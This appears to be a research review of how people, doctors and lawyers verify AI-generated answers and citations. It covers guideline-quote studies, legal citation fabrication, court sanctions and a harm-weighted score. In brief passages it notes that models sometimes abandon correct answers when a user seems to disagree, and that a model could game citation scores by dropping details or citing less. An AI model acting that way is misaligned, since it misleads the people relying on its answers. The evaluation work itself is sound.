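The survey probably overstates how much people check. Some participants said they always verified answers but also admitted accepting the model's summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited people through a university, LinkedIn and email, and 38% reported always verifying, which is high compared with other surveys the paper cites. In one by the consultancy EY, only 27% of people in Germany said they regularly checked AI-generated content. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

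Records of what people open would be more reliable than their own accounts, but these studies didn't compare such records at different stakes. Ding and colleagues recorded people hovering on answers to questions they had chosen themselves. The questions probably varied in importance, but the researchers sorted them by whether they were political, factual or complex, not by how much harm a wrong answer could do.

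## Clinical answers: quoted guidelines and how clinicians check them

Doctors have stronger reasons to check an answer than most people in these experiments, but often little time to do it. A verbatim quote from a clinical guideline should help them, because they could check a recommendation without opening another document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 current models can supply such quotes. Most models copied guideline text almost perfectly, but their quotes often covered only part of the claim.

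### From citation to support

The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, used four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They picked 74 subsections and had GPT-4o-mini write three questions about each, 222 in all: one about a fact, one about a described patient, and one about how to discuss a decision with a patient. For example, one question was how to classify the blood pressure of a 62-year-old man with obesity, diabetes and a reading of 145/90.

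DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the 14 models, selected the guideline sections relevant to each question, and every model received the same sections. The models were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim. They copied the quotes themselves and software checked for mistakes afterwards, whereas in GopherCite software had prevented the model from misquoting.

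Each claim then went through three checks:

1. Does the claim have a citation?
2. Does at least one of its quotes appear in the cited section? Software matched the text, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
3. Do the matching quotes support the whole claim? DeepSeek V4 Flash judged this from the question, the claim and the quotes, without the rest of the guideline.

Zhang and colleagues count a sentence as one claim even if it makes several statements, so a long sentence fails the third check if a single detail is unsupported.

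The table gives the percentage of claims left after each check for half of the models. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found the missing evidence in the same guideline sections.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | Quotes support the whole claim | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
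| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

### Accurate quotes that leave something out

In the first two checks, all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the guidelines, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quote. But of the 645 claims with a verbatim quote, only 244 had full support, 399 had partial support, and 2 had none.

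In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The guideline text it quoted gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A doctor could confirm the dose in seconds and easily assume that the quote covered the rest. The starting week may well be right, but the doctor would have to open the guideline to check it. In another answer, GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins but quoted a sentence that names both drugs without giving doses.

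Extra details like these accounted for 347 of the 401 claims from Claude Opus 5 that had a quote but lacked full support. Overstatements of the kind that Wang and colleagues studied were less common. In 40 cases the recommendation was stronger in the claim than in the quote, in 9 the claim covered a wider group of patients, and in 5 it presented an association as a cause.

The smallest models often failed at earlier stages. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes matched the guidelines, and it sometimes ended an answer with an uncited summary. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end, so a reader couldn't tell which citation supported which claim.

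### Why the quotes fell short

Among claims with a verbatim quote, Claude Opus 5 fully supported 37.8% and GPT-5.4 fully supported 76.9%. Sentence length explains only a small part of this gap. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which need more support, but if its sentences had been the same lengths as GPT-5.4's and it had kept its own success rate at each length, it would still have fully supported only about 45%.

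Claude Opus 5 didn't quote less, either. It gave about 1.6 quotes per claim, averaging 176 characters, while GPT-5.4 gave 1.7, averaging 150. The difference seems to come from which passages the models chose.

The sections that each model had read usually contained evidence for the missing details. When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Software confirmed that the new passages were verbatim, but no separate judge confirmed that they filled the gaps, so 85.1% may be too high.

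Part of the problem was that the instructions asked for a short quote. When the researchers asked instead for a quote that supported every point of the claim, full support rose to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. The gain for Claude Opus 5 is probably smaller than it looks, because the first run of the original test was unusually low. The model scored about 43% in two repeats of that test, and its score with the new instruction was about 13 points above the average of the three runs. Quotes also became 27% longer across all the models.

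Claude Opus 5 already quotes exactly, so these results suggest that a training reward would have to measure whether the quotes cover the whole claim. Even then, a model could score well by leaving details out of its claims. For example, if it left the starting week out of the aspirin advice, the quotes would fully support the claim, but the advice would be less useful to the doctor.

### How far to trust these scores

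Two of the researchers rated 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the model judge's ratings, and agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs. Both rated all 30 pairs that the judge had rated fully supported the same way, but they also gave that rating to 4 or 5 of the 30 it had rated partly supported. If the judge underrated Claude Opus 5's pairs to the same extent, the model's true rate of full support would be about 46%, still far below GPT-5.4's.

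Other judges also found a large gap. Among claims with a verbatim quote, GPT-5-mini rated 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. Grok 4.3's ratings were lower for both, at 29.6% and 64.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the tested models, also determined which sentences counted as claims, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this affected its own score.

The synthetic questions made the task easier than clinical work because a model wrote each one from a guideline subsection that contained the answer, while a real patient may have a problem that no guideline covers. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions. One approved them all, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for the remaining five.

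The study doesn't test whether the answers were right for a patient, or whether clinicians would read the quotes. It also counts every unsupported detail equally, whereas VetScore weights each one by the harm it could do.

### Earlier audits of web sources

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of the web pages that models cite in medical answers. The researchers put 800 common medical questions to seven models. Their software split the answers into statements and paired these with the cited sources, producing 58,000 pairs. A language model judged whether the source in each pair supported the statement, and doctors independently checked a sample of its judgments. *Generating Medical Errors*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that in an earlier version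 of the study, the judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, contained something that their sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers weren't fully supported. These figures suggest that the unsupported statements clustered in certain answers. If each statement had independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only about 17% of five-statement answers would have been fully supported, but just over half of all its answers were. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement should therefore be more suspicious of the others in the same answer.

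GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates are out of date. They also can't show whether citations have improved since, because SourceCheckup accepted support from anywhere in a source, while Zhang and colleagues required the quote itself to contain it. A statement could pass SourceCheckup even if a doctor had to search a long web page to find the support.

More recent audits show that medical answers still often have many sources or none. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions. About 9% of the summaries (327) cited nothing, and the rest averaged 8.5 sources. The summaries without citations tended to answer longer questions.

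Research agents, which search repeatedly before writing a report, can also cite real papers inaccurately. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which five agents wrote a dermatology literature review. Researchers could trace about 95% of the citations from the best agent, which was OpenAI's. But more than half of its cited statements subtly misrepresented the source, and an expert would have to read the papers to notice.

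### How clinicians say they check

Clinicians describe several ways of catching such errors. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week. The most common use was generating possible diagnoses, and some trainees asked about doses and treatments. Twelve had seen AI give false or contradictory information, with invented sources a typical example.

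| Method of checking | Trainees who described it (of 17) | Independent of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with a guideline or standard reference | 12 | Yes |
| Using their own medical knowledge | 9 | Yes, but only for what they already know |
| Checking the sources that the AI gives | 6 | Partly, because the AI chose them |
| Questioning the AI again | 6 | No |

The counts come from Dreher and colleagues, while the judgements in the last column follow from how each method works. The counts show how many trainees mentioned a method, not how often they used it.

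*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports similar accounts, given in 2025 by eight Dutch and seven American doctors. They described rereading answers, relying on their knowledge and gut feeling, challenging the model, and looking at its references. One Dutch doctor preferred the search tool Perplexity because it lists its sources, and became suspicious of an answer if it cited a website the doctor considered unreliable.

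Another Dutch doctor had no idea what was wrong with a very ill 60-year-old patient. With her consent, the doctor described the case to a language model, which suggested a rare disease. The doctor then checked the suggestion in a guidebook and concluded that the model was right.

### Which checks are independent

A check is independent if it could expose an error in the model's answer. A guideline that the doctor finds separately is independent because its text doesn't depend on that answer. For trainees who use Amboss, a German medical reference with its own AI, the check's independence depends on whether they read the reference article or another AI summary of it.

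A doctor's own knowledge is also an independent check on the answer, especially if they form a view before reading it. But it helps least when they ask about something unfamiliar, which is a common reason for asking. One German trainee acknowledged needing some knowledge to notice a mistake. Gut feeling is an even weaker check if it depends mainly on how plausible the answer sounds.

Tests of this ability give little reason for confidence. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, cite one in which final-year medical students had to judge AI answers and justify their verdicts. The median student did both correctly for 56% of the answers. In another, general practice trainees identified planted errors with an average accuracy of 55%. The tests may have been harder than everyday questions, but unlike the interviews, which recorded what doctors said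 about themselves, they measured performance.

Clinicians who open a cited source can discover that it doesn't support the claim, but they can't tell from it whether the model overlooked a newer guideline or a contrary study. They learn even less from a quick look at the publisher's name, because a paper in a reputable journal may have nothing to do with the claim.

Questioning the model again is the least independent way to check its answer. The model may repeat its mistake, or abandon a correct answer because the doctor seems to disagree, as models sometimes did in Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles. Asking for the evidence is more useful than asking whether the model is sure, because the doctor can look the evidence up.

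Nine of the German trainees also used AI to check assessments they had already made. One said that family doctors are more inclined to ask AI because, unlike hospital doctors, they have no senior physician to call. A Dutch doctor in Super and colleagues' study valued getting suggestions at once instead of waiting days for a specialist. Asking AI may be better than having no second opinion, but the specialist was a more independent check. A doctor who mentions the suspected diagnosis in the question may also prompt the model to agree, a risk that one German trainee raised.

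### Matching the check to the claim

Colson and Ballard propose teaching medical students to split an AI answer into separate claims and check each according to its type. They argue that a claim should require more evidence the more harm an error could cause, the faster the guidance changes, and the more specific the claim is to a study or patient. The table summarizes their advice.

| Type of claim | Minimum check | When to involve someone more senior or specialised |
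|---|---|---|
| Introductory explanation | Confirm important details in a textbook or course material | The topic is unfamiliar or disputed, or the claim could affect practice |
| Summary of a study | Compare it with the study's methods, results and limitations | The summary draws a clinical conclusion that the study doesn't |
| Current guideline | Open the issuing organisation's version and confirm the date and population | Guidelines conflict or a newer one has replaced them |
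| Drug dose | Use an authoritative drug reference, and check the patient's age, kidney function, pregnancy and other medicines | The patient has a high-risk factor or the dose is uncertain |
| Advice for a particular patient | Verify every claim that someone might act on, under a clinician's supervision | The claim affects diagnosis, treatment or another safety decision |

Their invented example is a claim that a new guideline recommends "Drug X" for all adults with a condition, that the drug is safe in kidney disease, and that a patient should start it today. The guideline could confirm the recommendation but might not mention kidneys. A drug reference could show whether the drug is safe in kidney disease, but not whether this patient wants the treatment. Confirming the first part gives no reason to trust the others, so a single quote confirming one part would leave the rest unsupported,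 as with the aspirin advice.

This is close to matching support to stakes, except that the reader does the checking. The advice deliberately doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, whereas the rule for when a check is worthwhile includes that chance. A fixed minimum is easier to teach, but it may require more checking than a busy doctor will do. Developers could apply the same table to models. For a question about a dose, the model could attach the relevant lines on kidney function, pregnancy and interactions as well as the line that gives the dose.

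Dutch doctors told Super and colleagues that models often default to American standards unless the user specifies otherwise. A model could quote an American guideline that fully supports its claim, and the claim would look well checked even if it were wrong for a patient in Utrecht.

### How OpenEvidence presents its sources

Many American doctors now use OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions using medical literature. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), drawing on NBC News reporting, says that doctors consulted it during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. About 60% of searches concern clinical decisions, such as what to do for a patient with a particular history. Doctors use the service for free, and advertising from drug and medical-device companies funds it.

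OpenEvidence gives a written summary and a list of linked references, according to a University of Toronto review (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). Some references carry labels, which the company explains in *Why Was This Source Cited?*. "Top Journal" means that a highly regarded journal published the research, and "New Research" means that it appeared within the past year. "Highly Relevant" means that the company's search algorithm rates the source as directly useful for the question. These labels may help a doctor decide what to open first, but none indicates that a particular passage supports a particular claim.

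OpenEvidence's references seem to be real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations it gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the cited papers supported the answers, which is where other systems often fail. OpenEvidence gave about 33 citations per prompt, so a doctor who spent one minute on each would need more than half an hour per answer.

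The list of references can also change when the same question is asked again. Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence's in-depth research tool the same question about cervical screening twice, a month apart, and got 13 references the first time and 23 the second. New research may justify some changes, but a doctor who wants to revisit the evidence behind a decision may not find the same list. An American doctor in Super and colleagues' study made a similar complaint about language models in general, and preferred textbooks because they provide a stable reference.

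In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American doctors compare OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which system had written which answer. For each pair, the doctors chose the better answer on measures such as accuracy and ease of verification. OpenEvidence came first on every measure.

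That last result is weak evidence that doctors can check OpenEvidence's answers more easily. In the main analysis, they saw the answers without citations, so they were judging how easy an answer seemed to verify. Doctors rating the same pair also agreed barely more than chance would predict on this question (a kappa of 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 on the others). The ranking was similar among doctors who did see citations, but the study didn't measure whether anyone used them. Half the comparisons took 127 seconds or less, which leaves little time to read two answers, rate them on five measures and open their sources.

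OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

### Do doctors open the sources?

Nobody seems to have published how often OpenEvidence's users open its references, so it is hard to know how much protection the links provide. Philip and Kurian (2026), in another review titled *OpenEvidence*, write that the links let users verify information and reduce the risk of inaccuracies, but this depends on users opening them.

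The general public rarely checks sources, as Pew's browsing data and Ding and colleagues' experiment showed. Doctors probably check more often, since they know more and a mistake could harm a patient. But they are also busy, and the interviews aren't enough to establish whether they do. Only 6 of the 17 German trainees mentioned checking the AI's sources, and people tend to overstate how much they verify.

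OpenEvidence could help by publishing how often doctors open a source for different kinds of question. If doctors opened sources much more often for doses than for background explanations, that would be good evidence that they match their checking to the stakes. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because doctors may instead compare the answer with a guideline on another website, which is a better check but leaves no record in OpenEvidence.

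## Legal research: how lawyers, courts and laypeople check AI output

Opposing lawyers and judges read what American lawyers file, a check that doctors usually don't face. Some lawyers still file citations that an AI system invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, combined their own research with public records and identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

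Newer models still fabricate citations. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT's free default model. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or it led to a case with a different name. The fabrication rate fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

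### Four steps in checking a citation

Suppose a tenant's lawyer argues that a landlord who keeps a deposit without giving a reason must repay double. The brief cites an earlier decision, quotes a sentence from it and gives a page number. Checking this citation takes four steps.

| What to confirm | What software can do | What the lawyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the citation and compare the names | Track down cases that the database lacks |
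| The quotation is accurate | Match the words against the decision | Find the page number if the free copy has none |
| The case supports the point | Flag claims that the decision contradicts or doesn't mention | Read the decision and judge whether it applies to the client's facts |
| The case is still good law | List later decisions that criticise or overrule it, using a commercial database | Decide whether those decisions affect the point |

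A case is good law if no later court or statute has overturned the rule it is cited for. A lawyer who doesn't check this can quote a real decision accurately and still be wrong about the law, just as a model can quote an outdated drug leaflet accurately and still be wrong about the drug.

Liu and colleagues tested how well software can do the first three steps. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by language models. They gave several models search tools and asked them to find the errors. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, largely because many free copies of decisions don't include the printed page numbers.

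GPT-5 also found 83.2% of the passages that misrepresented a case. That figure may overstate its ability, since 258 of the 300 added summaries were wrong and a model that marked all of them as wrong would have scored well.

False alarms were common. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, was right about 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5. As with the reference checkers that Kim and colleagues compared, an even larger share of the flags would probably be wrong in real briefs, where errors are rarer.

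Gaps in free databases caused some of the false alarms. CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, had no match for 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as fabricated, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed some of the others elsewhere. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law, so lawyers normally pay for a service such as Westlaw or LexisNexis to check that.

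### Does the case support the point?

The third step takes the most judgement, but software can do part of it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short descriptions of decisions by New York's highest court, giving them the full decision each time. A quarter of the descriptions were accurate, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added something the decision didn't mention.

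Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 97% accuracy, but it may have been helped by having also picked out the real examples on which the researchers modelled the descriptions. Overall, the seven models judged 15.4% of the descriptions with missing support to be supported, compared with 4.3% of those that contradicted the decision. A reader can find a contradiction in a single sentence, but has to read the whole decision to be sure that something is missing.

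In one example, a decision referred to a traffic offence only by its section number, while the description said the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. Many models accepted the description, apparently relying on memory for what the section covered. The description was true, so a lawyer might not mind. But a model that fills gaps from memory could also approve a rule that comes from a different case, and the lawyer would then cite the wrong authority.

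The models also sometimes confused the court's decision with a dissent, the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result. When a description attributed the majority's ruling to the dissent, or the dissent's view to the majority, the models detected the error 86% of the time on average. In the tenant's case, this mistake could make a losing argument look like binding law.

Even a perfect score on this test would leave the lawyer with work to do. A decision might say that a landlord must repay double, but only because that landlord had lied to the tenant. In a later case, the two sides might argue about whether the same rule covers a landlord who merely said nothing, and a judge would decide.

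### Tests of legal research tools

Lawyers can also buy AI tools that search a legal database before answering. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations before *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study, reported the first preregistered test of such products. It covered Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each gave incorrect or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, far from what the advertising promised but better than GPT-4, a general chatbot model of the period.

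These figures are more than two years old and don't describe the current products. They also count all faulty answers together, so a lawyer can't tell from the range which of the four steps to worry about.

A newer test, *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), does separate the steps, though for Chinese law. Seven systems, including two commercial legal products, each wrote 72 research reports. An automatic process scored every citation from 0 to 1 on whether the source existed, whether the report described it faithfully, and whether it supported the claim. The trust score for a citation is

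trust = existence × fidelity × applicability.

A real source (1) that the report describes half faithfully (0.5) and applies correctly (1) scores 0.5. An invented source scores 0, however the report describes or applies it.

Farui, one of the legal products, had the highest average trust score, at 0.91, but scored only 0.03 out of 1 for the amount of legal evidence it provided. A report with no citations automatically gets full marks for trust, so a developer who rewarded the trust score alone would encourage a model to cite less.

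Search tools didn't reliably make citations more trustworthy. When the researchers let a Qwen model search statutes, its evidence score rose from 0.32 to 0.34 and its trust score from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding case search raised the evidence score to 0.49 but lowered the trust score to 0.74. The model cited 146 cases with this tool, up from 4 without search tools, so a lawyer would have had many more decisions to read. Revising reports in response to feedback on all three parts of the score helped more than just removing citations to nonexistent sources.

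### Recalling a citation and auditing one

General chatbots can also answer legal questions without searching. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on this, using questions based on 1,000 American court decisions. In the recall tasks, models were given a legal question from a real decision and had to name the cases the court had cited, and none scored above 7 out of 100.

The models did much better when they had a citation to examine. They scored 41 to 76 at finding and correcting errors in citations, and 67 to 96 at judging whether a cited case was the right one for a described dispute.

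The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the tasks use different scoring rules. The recall score is harsh, since a real and relevant case gets no credit if the court didn't cite it. The score for judging cited cases may be too generous. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, scored highest, at 96, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91, compared with 70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It seems unlikely that these small models know more law than Claude Sonnet 4.5. They may have benefited from a general tendency to accept or reject the cases they were shown.

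Finding errors in citations is probably the better measure of auditing. On this task, SaulLM, a model trained on legal text, scored 76, and none of the others reached 60. Without a database, models are therefore poor at auditing, though still better at it than at recall.

When the models failed at recall, their answers rarely indicated it. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation. The researchers then told three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain. The share of low-scoring answers naming a specific case or citation fell by 37 percentage points for one model and 20 for another, but by less than 2 for the third. The instruction did not noticeably improve any model's accuracy.

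### Which steps lawyers skipped

Several court cases from 2026 show what happens when a lawyer skips a step in checking. In July, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer who had represented a former prison employee. According to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026), the other side said that the lawyer's brief cited two opinions that didn't exist and included at least five invented quotations. The lawyer admitted that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions" but never explained its source. The judges suspected AI, ordered the lawyer's side to pay legal fees and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Looking up the two opinions, which is the first and easiest step, would have shown that they didn't exist.

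The errors in a Delaware dispute over legal fees were harder to find because the cited decisions were real. The judge, Lori Will, addressed the errors in a letter to the lawyers (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*; Will, 2026). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that links to the court's rulings, describes what happened. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and hadn't verified the citations. He then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

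The lawyer had treated a failure at the third step as only a failure at the second. His correction also made the remaining errors harder to detect, because comparing the text with the source can catch an invented quotation but not a wrong paraphrase.

Brinsa reports that the attorney chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but didn't penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

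Written policies don't guarantee that anyone checks. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case discussed in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams argues that the policy was inadequate because it didn't specify how much checking the tool and the task required. This is a fair criticism when deciding how closely to read a decision, but nobody needs detailed guidance to look up whether a case exists. That takes about a minute and is worth doing every time.

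Penalties for missed AI errors vary, so lawyers can't easily predict them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a federal case in Delaware in which three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the third, who said he had received the brief at the last minute. In August, another federal judge, Choe-Groves (2026), declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous AI-drafted arguments without proper review, but warned that a repeat in the same case might lead to sanctions.

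### What the rules ask of lawyers

The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, its ethics guidance on generative AI, in 2024. Williams explains that the opinion advises lawyers to understand what a tool can and can't do, and to verify its output as much as the tool and task require. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". Lawyers can also draw on other people's expertise.

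This is similar to matching checks to stakes, although the opinion refers to the task and not directly to the harm an error could do. That harm often depends on the task. An invented case in an internal memo wastes a colleague's time, but in a filed brief it can damage the client's position and lead to sanctions.

Since June 2026, judges in New York's court system have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing to review it carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. By signing the filing, they certify that they reviewed it, but not that the review was good enough to catch any errors.

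### When checking uses up the time saved

AI may save lawyers hardly any time if they have to check everything it produces. The legal scholar Yuvaraj calls this the verification-value paradox. In Williams's summary, AI's efficiency gives lawyers more reason to verify its output by hand, which often leaves little net benefit.

In an invented example, a brief with 20 citations takes eight hours to research and write without AI, and half an hour to draft and edit with it. For each citation, confirming that the case exists, the quotation is accurate and the case is still good law takes five minutes. Reading the decision and judging whether it supports the point takes another 15 minutes.

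| How the lawyer checks (all figures invented) | Checking time | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps by hand | 6 h 40 min | 7 h 10 min | 50 min |
| Software does three steps, and the lawyer reads every decision | 5 h | 5 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Software does three steps, and the lawyer reads 5 key decisions in full and spends 5 minutes on a passage from each of the other 15 | 2 h 30 min | 3 h | 5 h |

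Automating three of the four steps removes only a quarter of the checking time, because reading takes most of it. The lawyer saves much more by reading in full only the decisions on which the argument depends. A model could also help most here, by attaching the passage that supports each point and any limits the court placed on it. The example leaves out the time spent on false alarms, which could be substantial with the tools Liu and colleagues tested.

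The third approach is riskier than the others because a short passage may omit the reason a decision doesn't apply. Williams argues that lawyers don't have the evidence to take such risks sensibly. To check less, they would need to know how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, how serious each type of error is, and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. These correspond to the quantities on the left side of the rule for when a check is worthwhile.

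An overall error rate wouldn't be enough, because a misspelled name, an invented case and a misread argument differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. A lawyer who has successfully used a tool to summarise short documents has little evidence about how well it drafts arguments from long ones. Developers also update the models, so past results can become unreliable.

Williams also distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An invented case is an error of commission, which a lawyer can detect by looking up the citation. Leaving out a recent ruling against the tenant is an error of omission. Nothing in the draft reveals it, so the lawyer can find the ruling only by repeating some of the research. A lawyer could spend nearly seven hours checking all 20 citations and still miss it, so the paradox is somewhat worse than the table implies.

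Lawyers do have good evidence about one kind of AI, the software that sorts documents by relevance before a trial. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade, and its users can estimate how many relevant documents it missed by having people label a sample. Williams acknowledges that drafting is harder to measure, because each document is unique and a single invented case in a brief is unacceptable even if the average error rate is low. To address this, Williams proposes shared tests that researchers keep up to date, along with software that firms can use to test tools on their own documents.

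Liu and colleagues' results by type of error suggest that lawyers should leave most quotation matching to software and spend their time on what the cases mean. But the results measure how well AI detects planted errors, and a lawyer also needs to know how often a drafting tool makes each kind of error and how often human reviewers miss it.

### People without a lawyer

A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may ask a chatbot to write their legal argument. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 Reddit posts from 2023 to early 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. Most had used ChatGPT, and 77% had used AI to draft documents such as demand letters and court filings.

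Only about 17% reported checking the advice themselves. More than half of these compared answers from several chatbots, which can reveal disagreements but isn't a very independent check, since two models can make the same mistake. Separately, in 30 of the 153 cases (19.6%), people asked Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while there was still time to act on the replies.

Most of the posts mention neither kind of check, though some of these people may have checked without saying so. The sample also leaves out everyone who used AI but never posted about it. The study therefore can't show how often laypeople check legal advice, but it gives no sign that checking is routine.

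Some people had little reason to doubt the advice because it seemed to work. One user said a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Such a letter can succeed even if its legal argument is wrong, provided the recipient doesn't check it either. An opponent with a lawyer is more likely to check. People reported a good outcome in 50.0% of disputes with another unrepresented person and 25.8% of disputes with someone who had a lawyer. These figures come from small, self-reported samples, and disputes that involve lawyers may be harder to win anyway.

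Laypeople also have fewer ways to check, since they usually have only free databases. Canada has a free public database that covers nearly all court decisions since 2001, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that considered it simple to look up a case there. They argue that American courts can't reasonably assume the same.

Asking on Reddit is free, but the quality of the replies depends on the forum. On legal forums, 65.9% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11.3% on technology forums. However, posts on legal forums averaged only 2.5 replies, compared with 38.4 on technology forums. The average technology post therefore received about four substantive replies, more than the average legal post, but the user had to find them among more than 30 others.

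## VetScore: weighting unsupported claims by the harm they could do

Most citation scores count a wrong page number and an invented ruling as one error each, though the invented ruling does far more damage. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each claim by the harm it could do if it were wrong. It scores answers to vets' questions in which a model quotes short excerpts from published papers.

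### How the score works

Software first cuts the answer into segments, usually about a sentence long, each with its own citations. A language model then splits each segment into separate claims and rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, so the rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. In a separate step, the model decides whether the quoted excerpts support each claim. Claims in a segment with no citation count as unsupported.

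The last step combines the two judgements:

score = 1 − (weight of unsupported claims ÷ weight of all claims)

The weight of a claim is its harm rating raised to the power 2.426.

| Harm rating | If the claim is wrong | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It directly harms the patient | A drug dose | 49.6 |
| 4 | The vet chooses the wrong treatment | The recommended first drug to try | 28.9 |
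| 3 | Care is worse than it could be | The share of animals that responded to a treatment | 14.4 |
| 2 | The vet is misled but does nothing differently | How a drug works | 5.4 |
| 1 | Nothing changes in the clinic | The statistical test a study used | 1.0 |

An unsupported dose therefore counts as much as about nine unsupported claims about how drugs work. Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight if all five ratings were equally common. The exponent is a design choice, not an estimate of how much harm each kind of error causes.

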